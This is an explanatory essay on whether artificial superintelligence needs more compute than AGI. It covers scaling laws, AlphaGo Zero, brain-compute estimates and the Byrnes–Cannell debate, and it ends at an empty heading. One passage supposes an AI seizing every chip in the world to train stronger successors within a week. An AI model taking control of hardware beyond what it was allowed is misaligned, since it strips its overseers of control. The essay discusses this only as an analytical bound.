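# Does superintelligence need more compute than AGI? The arguments about machines designing their successors

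## What "more compute" can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a person at most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system far more capable than people at most of those tasks. Many people who write about AI expect ASI to follow AGI. Some of them think ASI will need much more computing power, or "compute", while others think an AGI could design a smarter successor on the computers it already has. Both positions are hard to assess as usually stated, because "compute" can refer to at least four different amounts. These differ greatly in size, and one can fall while another rises.

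### AGI and superintelligence

AGI and superintelligence have no agreed definitions. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) take AGI to mean roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at some tasks, since current systems already exceed people at many. For superintelligence, they require a system to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As a guide, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. A superintelligence would reliably do better in perhaps a tenth of the time.

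Other definitions are less demanding. In a 1965 passage quoted in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of a machine that far surpasses any individual person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Genewein and colleagues accept that even a system that only matches experts in every field would arguably be a form of superintelligence. They also say that a single superintelligence could consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and a million copies take about a million times the compute of one.

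### Counting calculations

Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A count of FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while FLOP per second measures its speed. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second.

OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* shows how to estimate the total compute used to train a model. AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, trained for five to six days on two graphics cards, each with a peak speed of about 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP per second. OpenAI multiplied that speed by two cards, by five and a half days, and by one third because chips rarely run at their peak. The result is about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, which an H100 at full speed would complete in under ten minutes. Such estimates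 can be off by a factor of two or more, which is tolerable when comparing amounts that differ by factors of thousands.

### Four kinds of compute

| Kind | What it counts | Question about superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Running compute | Operating the finished system, per second or per task | Could it run on the hardware that runs an AGI? |
| Training compute | The final training run, which sets the system's internal parameters | Would it take a larger run than AGI took? |
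| Experiment compute | The trial runs that show which design works | How much testing must come before the final run? |
| Designer compute | Running the AI systems that do the research | How much machine thinking does the design work take? |

These questions can have different answers, because a design might take an enormous number of trials to find but little compute to train and even less to run.

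Training compute has the best public record, so most published trends describe it. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) counts only the final run, because developers generally do not report the compute they used before it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. It puts the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments at various scales, artificial training data, and models that were never released, so not all of it is experiment compute in the strict sense. These are shares of spending in dollars, and the final runs' share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher because they keep chips busier than experiments do.

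Public figures for the compute used to run models mostly cover whole companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that it split its compute that year roughly evenly between research and serving its products, which had around a billion users. The total is therefore a poor guide to how much compute one copy of a model needs, which is the figure that matters for whether a superintelligence could run on modest hardware.

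Designer compute is the newest of the four, since until recently the designers were all people. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, guessed that designer compute took 1% of a leading company's compute in 2024 and would take 6% by late 2027. Dean also guessed that the share for experiments would rise from 4% to 35% over the same period, reasoning that research labour would become plentiful and the chips to test ideas on would become scarce. During 2027 the most capable model in the forecast shrinks from about 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion, while its ability goes from that of a median human researcher to far beyond that of any human. Dean labels this part of the forecast a best guess, and the 4% for experiments in 2024 looks low beside Denain and Wu's later estimates. Still, the forecast is a coherent picture in which superintelligence needs more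 experiment compute but less running compute per copy.

Something similar seems to have happened already on a small scale. OpenAI released the language models GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in 2025, and GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, such as coding. It probably took less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers first train such a model to predict text (pre-training) and then train it further on particular skills (post-training). Epoch AI roughly estimates that new post-training methods gave the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. But OpenAI had to work out how to use those methods, and its projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI concludes that developing GPT-5, experiments included, probably took more compute than developing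 GPT-4.5. These are outside estimates, since OpenAI did not publish the training figures.

### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's Go programs from 2016 and 2017 are a clearer example, with published numbers. In March 2016 a version called AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. It ran on 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips, spread across many machines. The next year, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) described AlphaGo Zero, which ran on a single machine with 4 TPUs. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 under the same match conditions as the Lee Sedol games.

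A much stronger player needed far fewer chips to play, 4 instead of 48, though this is not an exact ratio of FLOP. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, credit both better hardware and better algorithms for the efficiency gains from one version of AlphaGo to the next.

Training AlphaGo Zero took far more machinery than playing a single game with it. The system started from random play, with no human games to learn from. In each position, a search guided by a neural network simulated 1,600 lines of play and chose a move. The training procedure then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner, and the improved network made the next round of searches stronger. Over about three days, the system played 4.9 million games against itself, at roughly 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts around 200 moves, one machine playing one game at a time would need about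 twelve years to play them all, and finishing in three days would take about 1,500 such machines.

A second version of AlphaGo Zero, with a network twice as deep, trained for 40 days on 29 million games. Epoch AI lists AlphaGo Zero and its relative AlphaGo Master as the first models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, over ten times as much as any earlier model. So the same program that cut the number of chips needed to play also used a record amount of compute in training.

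The program's running compute could also vary. Silver and colleagues rated the players on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The larger network scored 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. When it played the move it rated most likely, without any search, it scored 3,055, slightly below the first published AlphaGo. The training was the same for both scores, so the difference came entirely from computation during play.

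The team also used experiment compute. They tuned the search settings with a network from a preliminary run, then tuned them again for the 40-day run with the network from the three-day run.

AlphaGo Zero used no designer compute, in the sense of compute for AI systems doing the research. Seven of the paper's authors designed and wrote the learning algorithm. Training changed the values of the network's parameters but left its architecture, the learning rule and the search procedure as people had written them. This was so even though training ran without human intervention and Silver and Hassabis describe the program as its own teacher. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a more capable system can need less compute to run, at least in a game with exact rules and a clear winner, but it is no evidence about whether an AI system can design its successor.

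### Scaling laws and effective compute

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's error falls as its compute, data or size grows. Researchers find it by training models of different sizes, measuring their errors and fitting a curve. The curve is often close to a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining error by about the same proportion. Genewein and colleagues judge that such laws have predicted progress well over limited ranges, but note cases where simple versions failed. Even an accurate scaling law relates compute only to error on some test, and nobody has established what error on which test would amount to superintelligence.

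The formula also holds only for a given set of methods, and methods improve. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute needed to match AlexNet's 2012 results has fallen about threefold a year, and that language models showed similar gains. They also report a more recent estimate of about sixfold a year for modern models.

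Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. Suppose a company's largest training run in the base year uses 10^26 FLOP. A year later the company has more chips and uses 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and its new algorithms need only a third as much compute for the same result. The second run has an effective compute of 12 × 10^26 FLOP, twelve times the first, although the chips did only four times as many calculations. Genewein and colleagues estimate about the same pace for the whole field. They multiply 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for growing investment and 3 for better algorithms, and round the result down to tenfold a year.

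With efficiency changing this fast, whether superintelligence needs "more compute than AGI" depends on which AGI it is compared with. Suppose a superintelligence always takes 100 times the training compute of an AGI built with the same methods. If efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, after five years every system will take about 1/243 of the compute it would have taken at the start. A superintelligence built at that point would need less than half the physical compute that the first AGI needed, but still 100 times as much as an AGI built the same day. The claim that superintelligence needs more compute and the claim that it needs less could both be correct descriptions of this case.

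### The two claims

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. Genewein and colleagues use the term broadly enough to include self-play like AlphaGo Zero's, but the dispute about successors mainly concerns AI systems that produce better designs and code.

The claim that superintelligence needs more compute than AGI could be true of training a system but false of running it. For either kind of compute, the comparison may be between systems built with the same methods or between systems built years apart.

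The second claim is that designing a successor takes more compute than running the designer. If the designer only thinks, the design takes exactly the compute used to run the designer while it works. It takes more only if the designer also has to run experiments, or if the total includes training the successor. The second claim therefore depends largely on how much of the design work an AI system could do by thinking alone.

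## The case that superintelligence needs more compute

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, and AI systems became far more capable over the same period. Genewein and colleagues attribute the recent success of AI to this scaling. If the pattern continues past human level, a superintelligence will be trained with more compute than the first AGI was, and it may also need more hardware to run.

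### Scaling laws

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Its error, or loss, is higher the less probability it gives to the tokens that actually come next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that with a well-chosen model size, loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the training compute. Halving the loss therefore takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

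That formula has no floor, and Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that it must eventually fail, because even a perfect model could not know exactly what a writer will put next. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula with a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, so only the other two terms are reducible. *Predict before you train* (2026) gives the fitted exponents as α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so for a fixed compute budget C, a larger model has to train on less text. With the best split of compute between model size and data, the reducible loss falls as C to the power −αβ/(α + β), or about −0.154. Halving it takes about 90 times as much compute, or about 100 times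 with the exponent rounded to −0.15.

The figures of a million and a hundred measure different things, since Kaplan's exponent describes the whole loss and Hoffmann's describes only the reducible part, which is the loss above a fixed floor. Suppose a model has a loss of 3 and the floor is 1.69, the value in Hoffmann's fit. Halving the whole loss would take it to 1.5, below the floor, which no amount of compute could achieve. Halving the reducible part would take the loss to about 2.35 and require about 90 times more compute.

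Newer work mostly supports this reading. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, compared ten earlier studies and found that nearly all give an exponent near 0.05 when the formula has no floor. Hoffmann's data also give an exponent near 0.05 without a floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving out the floor can easily make an exponent look less than half its real size. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, derive an exponent of 1/6 for the reducible loss and find that it fits Hoffmann's data well.

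| Estimate | What halves | Exponent | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | Whole loss | 0.050 | About 1,000,000 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | Reducible loss | 0.154 | About 90 times |
| GPT-4 (2023), from a chart read by Ferbach and colleagues | Reducible loss | 0.120 | About 320 times |
| Liu and Gore, 2026 | Reducible loss | 1/6 | 64 times |

Ferbach and colleagues' own models, which had up to 2.6 billion parameters, gave a less favourable estimate. No single exponent fitted their loss well. Loss fell quickly at first and then more slowly, and the slower component had an exponent of about 0.03. Halving that component would take roughly ten billion times more compute. But the largest runs used only about 10^21 FLOP, so this may be weak evidence about frontier models.

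Liu and Gore argue that the scaling exponents come from general features of current language models, such as the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. Better data and designs would then lower the whole loss curve without making it steeper. If so, new methods could save a lot of compute, but each further halving of the reducible loss would still take 64 times as much compute as the last. Liu and Gore call this a hypothesis, and there is already evidence against a strong version of it. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports changes that improve the exponent itself, including growing a large model from a smaller trained one instead of starting from scratch.

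Extending these curves very far is also risky. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a test in which Hoffmann's formula was fitted to small training runs and used to predict larger ones, with up to 50 times the compute of the largest small run. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. Kaplan and colleagues found that their own formulas would contradict each other at around 10^24 FLOP, where the predicted loss fell below what the amount of training data should allow. Developers have since trained models with about a hundred times that much compute.

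A larger gap in the argument is that scaling laws predict loss, not intelligence. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would bring better performance on useful tasks, and suggested that smooth progress in loss could hide sudden changes in ability. Genewein and colleagues say nobody can yet settle definitively whether each equal gain in capability requires multiplying effective compute, which would make progress slow, or whether capability grows in proportion to effective compute, which would make it very fast. So scaling laws give good reason to expect that a better model built with the same methods needs a much larger training run, but we can't use them to work out how much better a superintelligence has to be.

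### Longer thinking and more copies

A trained model can also do better by using more compute on each question. Reasoning models, for example, write out intermediate steps before they answer. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that each token takes about two FLOP per parameter. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore need about 2 × 10^14 FLOP for a direct answer of 100 tokens. If it first wrote 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it would need about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, a thousand times more. Making many attempts in parallel and choosing the best multiplies the compute again.

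AlphaGo Zero gained more than 2,000 rating points from searching before each move. For current systems, Genewein and colleagues list results that frontier models can reach only by using a lot of compute. One is OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in finite time. If the hardest questions continue to require the longest runs, a superintelligence could need far more compute to run than an AGI, even if the two had the same parameters.

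Genewein and colleagues judge, however, that today's models reach a plateau fairly quickly as they get more time to think, and that this kind of scaling would not be enough to turn an AGI into a superintelligence. Developers can train the next model on the results of long thinking, as AlphaGo Zero's training did with its search. The next model can then quickly give an answer that used to take a long search. This reduces the compute needed to run the model but increases the compute needed to train it.

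Running more copies is the other way to use more hardware. As a guide to superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues suggest tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years. At the low end, 10,000 experts would do 100,000 years of work in that time. If one copy of an AGI does an expert's work at an expert's pace, finishing that work in one year would take roughly 100,000 copies. Faster copies would reduce the number needed but not the total compute. This estimate assumes that the work can be divided cleanly among the copies, and it depends on how superintelligence is defined. I. J. Good's definition requires only that a machine surpass any individual person, so it implies no particular number of copies.

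### The time hierarchy theorem

In one sense, more computing time provably helps, however good the software is. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem, whose first version Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965.

Complexity theory describes a program's running time by how its number of steps grows with the length of its input, n. By the time hierarchy theorem, if one time limit grows sufficiently faster than another, some yes-or-no problems have a program that always solves them within the larger limit, but none that always solves them within the smaller one. For example, some problems are solvable in n³ steps but not in n² steps. On the standard model of a computer, it is enough for the larger limit to outgrow the smaller by a little more than a logarithmic factor.

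The proof constructs such a problem using a program D, which takes another program's code as input. D runs that program on the program's own code for as long as the larger limit allows and, if it gets an answer, outputs the opposite. If the other program always finishes within the smaller limit, D has time to finish simulating it, provided the code includes enough meaningless padding for the larger limit to cover the simulation's overhead. D's answer on that padded code then differs from the other program's. So no program within the smaller limit can solve the problem that D solves within the larger one.

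So no improvement in algorithms can make the smaller limit as good as the larger one for every problem. The proof uses an artificial problem, but the theorem also has consequences for more familiar ones. If chess is extended to boards of any size, a program that always plays perfectly needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the board.

The theorem is much weaker as an argument about superintelligence. It concerns programs that must be right on every input, however long, which people rarely need. Genewein and colleagues note that perfect play in ordinary chess would require a prohibitively large search, yet chess programs play extremely well with far less compute by using good approximations. The theorem also does not establish where AGI or superintelligence would fall among the time limits. Both might work within the same limit, with the superintelligence making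 better use of it.

The time hierarchy theorem also doesn't show which practical problems need more time. Many computer scientists assumed that 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, takes exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted this assumption, known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic also posted a refutation. The theorem still stands, but the best known method for a task may not be the fastest possible one.

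### The scaling pathway

Scaling is one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues discuss. The others are new kinds of algorithm, groups of agents working together, and recursive improvement. They estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year, which would multiply it by ten billion in ten years. For every copy of an AI that can run today, ten billion could run then, which is more than the number of people. Only two of the three factors behind that estimate, cheaper hardware and growing investment, add physical compute, and together they multiply it by about 3.75 each year (1.5 × 2.5).

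Part of the case comes from theory. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. No computer can run it, but programs can approximate it, and some approximations are guaranteed to improve as they get more compute. So in principle, compute alone would be enough to reach superintelligence. In practice, brute-force approximations need rapidly growing amounts of compute for modest gains. Working AI systems narrow the search with assumptions that developers build in or that the systems learn from data. Genewein and colleagues expect these assumptions to limit the systems eventually, so that further progress will need new ideas as well as more compute.

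But Genewein and colleagues also consider what would happen if individual systems stopped improving near human level while effective compute kept growing. Developers could then run millions or billions of AGIs, each much faster than today's hardware allows. They find it hard to deny that this would be a step up to superintelligence. For them, the main question about this route may be how long scaling can continue.

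They are less sure what it will cost. On conservative assumptions, they expect the cost of running a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. But they warn that more advanced systems might require much more compute, and that a large share of useful work might need those systems. They think this is especially likely in contests such as cyber-defence, where attackers and defenders both gain from using more compute. The warning is plausible, but they don't estimate how much compute a superintelligence would need.

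Genewein and colleagues also list seven frictions that could slow the move from AGI to superintelligence:

- Good training data may run out. One estimate they cite has this happening to high-quality text later this decade.
- Money, chips and energy may not keep growing fast enough.
- Large neural networks of the present kind may prove insufficient at any size.
- Research may get harder as the easier discoveries run out. Keeping chips improving on trend takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s.
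- Systems that learn mainly from human concepts may be unable to form new ones.
- Developers may lack good tests of general ability above human level, and without them they cannot tell which changes help.
- Governments or the public may slow development deliberately.

The shortage of data could itself raise the need for compute, because developers can replace human text with simulations and model-written examples, which take computation to produce. Genewein and colleagues think the need for money and chips could become a major obstacle if progress relies only on scaling, but may matter little if progress comes mainly from better algorithms.

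Chip supply has already shaped some decisions. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in 2025 that earlier GPT models were each roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that this run would have used about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them for users and experiments. OpenAI chose a smaller run and more post-training instead. This supports the view that scaling paused because chips were short and there were options that needed less compute, rather than because the gains from scaling had ended. But the article also notes that xAI's Grok 4 trained on more data than any other model at the time and was not markedly better than smaller rivals.

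### Claims by industry leaders

In October 2024 Masayoshi Son, chief executive of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, predicted superintelligence by 2035, defining it as 10,000 times smarter than a human brain. He said it would take 400 gigawatts of power, 200 million chips and $9 trillion. Neither the edited interview transcript in Wallstreetcn's *Super AI will be 10,000 times smarter than the human brain* (2024) nor Techzine's *Nine trillion dollar investment in ‘Super-AI’ isn’t that much, says SoftBank CEO* contains a calculation behind these figures. Reuters' *SoftBank's Son says artificial super intelligence to exist by 2035* (2024) gives the total as $900 trillion instead of $9 trillion.

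The figures work out at 2 kilowatts and $45,000 per chip, which is plausible for an AI chip and its share of a data centre. If the chips were H100s, there would be nearly 120 times as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, measured in H100 equivalents. But the figures don't show that 200 million chips would produce a mind 10,000 times smarter than a person's. If intelligence grew in proportion to the number of chips, one human-level system would need 20,000 of them, and Son gave no reason to think it grows that way.

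In July 2026 Son gave a new estimate of AI spending, almost $5 trillion a year for data centres, chips and energy (Ono, 2026, *‘Those who condemn AI are themselves spitting upward’*). The Next Web's *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040* reported that he also predicted AI data centres would need 3 terawatts of power by 2040, and that he did not explain how he reached the spending figure. Son argued that the spending would be affordable if AI made up 20% of the world economy. His argument supports the claim that companies could pay for the hardware, but it gives no reason to think superintelligence requires it.

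Son also expects 100 trillion AI agents by 2040. If all of them ran at once on 3 terawatts, each would have 0.03 watts, while a human brain uses about 20. Taken literally, the figures imply that the total power is enormous because there are so many agents, each running on very little hardware.

In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, mainly compute and data. Each equal step in intelligence would then require multiplying resources by the same factor. If that factor were ten, a superintelligence two steps above AGI would need 100 times the resources, and one six steps above would need a million times. Altman cited scaling laws in support, but those describe loss, a measure of prediction error, and the essay gives no scale for counting the steps.

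### Efficiency gains

The compute needed for a fixed level of performance keeps falling, which is the most direct reply to all these arguments. Developers can therefore meet a requirement for more compute by waiting for better algorithms instead of buying more chips. A hundredfold reduction takes about 4.2 years (log 100 / log 3) if efficiency triples each year, and two years if it improves tenfold each year.

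| Saving needed | At 3× a year | At 6× a year | At 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 2 years |
| 100,000 times | 10.5 years | 6.4 years | 5 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 12.6 years | 7.7 years | 6 years |

The threefold and sixfold estimates for training are the right rates to use for physical compute. Genewein and colleagues also estimate a gain of about threefold for running openly available models. Their tenfold rate is for effective compute, which also counts cheaper and more numerous chips. Altman also writes in his essay that the price of using a given level of AI falls tenfold a year, but that price depends on competition and hardware as well as algorithms.

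The reply is also limited because the savings were measured on tasks that some system could already do, and nobody can measure them for a level of ability that no system has reached. Better algorithms usually reduce the compute that AGI needs as well, so the gap in compute between an AGI and a superintelligence built at the same time may not close.

Even so, the scaling argument doesn't necessarily imply a need for more chips. If better algorithms count as extra resources in Altman's formula, threefold efficiency gains each year would give a developer with a fixed stock of chips the equivalent of ten times the resources about every two years.

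## The case that superintelligence could run on modest hardware

The human brain runs on about 20 watts and fits inside a skull, so general intelligence does not require a larger machine or more power than that. Over thirty years, a brain uses about 5 megawatt-hours of energy, which the largest AI data centre of 2026 can draw in about 17 seconds. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) write in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* that brains learn over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy than modern AI systems. Some researchers conclude that a better algorithm would let AI reach human-level intelligence on a small computer and far exceed that level soon afterwards.

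### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes gives a detailed version of this view in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). "Foom" is slang for a sudden jump from unimpressive AI to superintelligence. Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI and its dangers, describes the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as more or less a single learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The design must be simple enough for the human genome to encode, and it changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet it enabled humans to invent farming, science and computers, which have no obvious connection to life on the savannah. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which researchers could discover.

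Companies have spent billions of dollars on AI without finding such a core. Byrnes replies that simple ideas can stay hidden for a long time, and compares the search to efforts to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that was still unproven in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. He expects people to find the missing algorithm, probably with some help from language models as research tools.

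Byrnes assumes the next two steps without arguing for them in the essay. He believes that language models will never become superintelligent, however far developers extend them. He also guesses that the missing algorithm would need only about one gaming graphics card, both to run at human speed and to learn everything from scratch, and he has defended this guess elsewhere. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what language models used in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a thousandth would be about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which ten H100s at full speed could finish in 23 days.

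Byrnes argues for the last step, from the first impressive brain-like system to superintelligence. He thinks it might take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, and at most about two years of calendar time. By his reading, the same step takes millions of person-years of research in the AI 2027 scenario. His reason for the difference is that language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which lets them progress quickly to roughly what people already know but may not help them go further. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaGo Zero did. If it could reach human-level understanding that way, it could probably keep improving with little extra research. Byrnes also lists ways to improve on the brain: more neurons, higher speed, stronger curiosity, copying, and faster communication between copies. He cannot see what bottleneck would hold such a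 system near human level for long.

This is an argument that the last step needs little research, but the step could still need a lot of compute, because more neurons, higher speed and more copies all take more hardware. Byrnes pictures a superintelligence as a million fast, scaled-up copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, each doing months or years of thinking in a day. At a hundred times human speed, they would do as much thinking as 100 million human-speed minds, and he guesses they would need something like 100 million graphics cards. His picture is consistent, because he expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level systems, but only the first human-level system in it runs on modest hardware.

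### How much the brain computes

The usual source for estimates of the brain's computing power is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith's main method counts signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of one signal, matching the whole brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

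Carlsmith compared this with estimates scaled up from computer models of the visual system, and with an upper limit based on the brain's energy use. He judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is required at less than 10%.

A single H100 chip matches the middle estimate of the human brain's computation, 10^15 FLOP per second. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain would perform about 10^24 FLOP in that time. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 500 times as much.

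| Brain's FLOP per second | H100s to match it | Thirty-year total (FLOP) | Thirty-year lives in Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.01 | 10^22 | 50,000 |
| 10^15 | 1 | 10^24 | 500 |
| 10^17 | 100 | 10^26 | 5 |
| 10^21 | 1,000,000 | 10^30 | 0.0005 |

On the middle estimate, Grok 4's training took as much calculation as 500 people do by the age of thirty. Even at the top of Carlsmith's plausible range, it took as much as five people do. The largest data centre of December 2025 could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month (Lee, 2025, *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*), and 20 such runs equal about 400 thirty-year lives. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP and the price of that compute at about $200,000, falling to about $30,000 within five years.

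If these estimates are anywhere near right, something other than a shortage of FLOP kept the AI systems of 2025 from matching people. The brain may, as Byrnes argues, have a much better learning algorithm, or a count of FLOP may leave out something important. Carlsmith warns that a computer matching the brain would also need enough memory, fast enough access to it, and software that may be very hard to create.

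Memory could make a large difference to how much hardware is needed. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Jacob Cannell agrees that one high-end chip can do about as many calculations as a brain, but estimates that it has less than a thousandth of the memory. Holding one brain-sized network would therefore take about 1,000 chips, which could then run about 1,000 copies of it at once. That still averages one chip per mind, but a single mind could not run on a single chip. Byrnes estimates that the brain stores much less. He first put the amount at 10 gigabytes or less, then raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes after considering Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised thousands of books. That much would fit on one or two data-centre chips, though not on a typical gaming card.

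The comparison with training runs can even reverse if we measure how much data moves in and out of memory instead of counting FLOP. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Cannell estimates that a brain performs between 10^23 and 10^25 memory operations in about thirty years, while GPT-4's training took about 10^22. By that measure, GPT-4 had less training than a person gets in thirty years, perhaps much less. Both figures are rough, but the comparison depends heavily on whether FLOP is the right unit.

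### Cannell's argument from efficiency

Cannell, an engineer with a background in graphics chips and neuroscience, accepts that human-level AI could need fairly little compute, but disputes how much further AI could improve. His argument begins with Landauer's principle, the result in physics that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, or 0.02 electronvolts. A fast, reliable switch needs more, up to about 1 electronvolt.

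Cannell uses this to estimate the least power a practical machine would need to do what the brain does. Sending signals along the brain's wiring would take between 0.1 and 1 watt. He gets a similar figure for the synapses by treating each signal through a synapse as a multiplication that involves around 100,000 charged particles. The brain uses about 10 watts by his count, which is within roughly a factor of ten of this minimum. A graphics chip uses about 300 watts for a similar amount of calculation.

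Cannell was arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who predicts that AI will probably wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky wrote that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. Cannell replies that the brain performs perhaps 10^14 synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, or about 600,000 electronvolts per operation. A millionfold improvement would leave less than 1 electronvolt for each, which is barely enough to flip one switch reliably and far too little for a multiplication.

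In Yudkowsky's view, chips could still improve by a factor of up to a million after AI reaches human level, and an AI might achieve this quickly. Cannell's view implies that engineers will have used up most of the possible improvement by the time their machines match the brain. He also doubts that software could suddenly become thousands of times more efficient, since evolution and human researchers have searched widely and arrived at neural networks.

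*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* uses this to estimate a limit on how fast an AI could improve. Suppose each level above human takes ten times the training compute of the one before. In 2023 the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips, together capable of about 10^26 FLOP a day. If a human-level system takes 10^26 FLOP to train, an AI that seized every chip could not quite train the next level in a week. If it takes only 10^24, the AI might get three levels up in that time.

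The stock of chips has since grown a great deal. *Largest AI Data Center* (2026) puts sales through 2025 at the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s, which could do about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP in a week. That is enough for about two levels in the first case and four in the second, by Cannell's method. His limit therefore partly reflected how many chips existed in 2023, although it is extreme to assume that an AI controls every chip in the world.

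Several people, including two experts whom Carlsmith consulted, think the brain is far from the theoretical limits. Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, 2020). David Wolpert pointed out that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its length (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*, 2020). *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by DaemonicSigil, responds directly to Cannell.

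Part of this disagreement is about what the limit is. Cannell means the limit for conventional machines, which erase information as they work. He sets aside reversible computers, which would avoid most erasure but which nobody knows how to build at a useful scale. He claims only that no practical design could use much less energy than the brain without being worse in some other way, such as size or speed. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023) calls DaemonicSigil's reply unconvincing because it seems to rely on reversible computing.

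Even if Cannell is right about the hardware, the brain may perform more operations than thinking requires. He estimated how much energy the brain's operations use, which is little evidence of whether a mind needs all of them. Developers can often remove many of the connections in an artificial neural network with little effect on its answers, and one participant in the debate suggested that something similar could be true of the brain.

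### Ten billion brains

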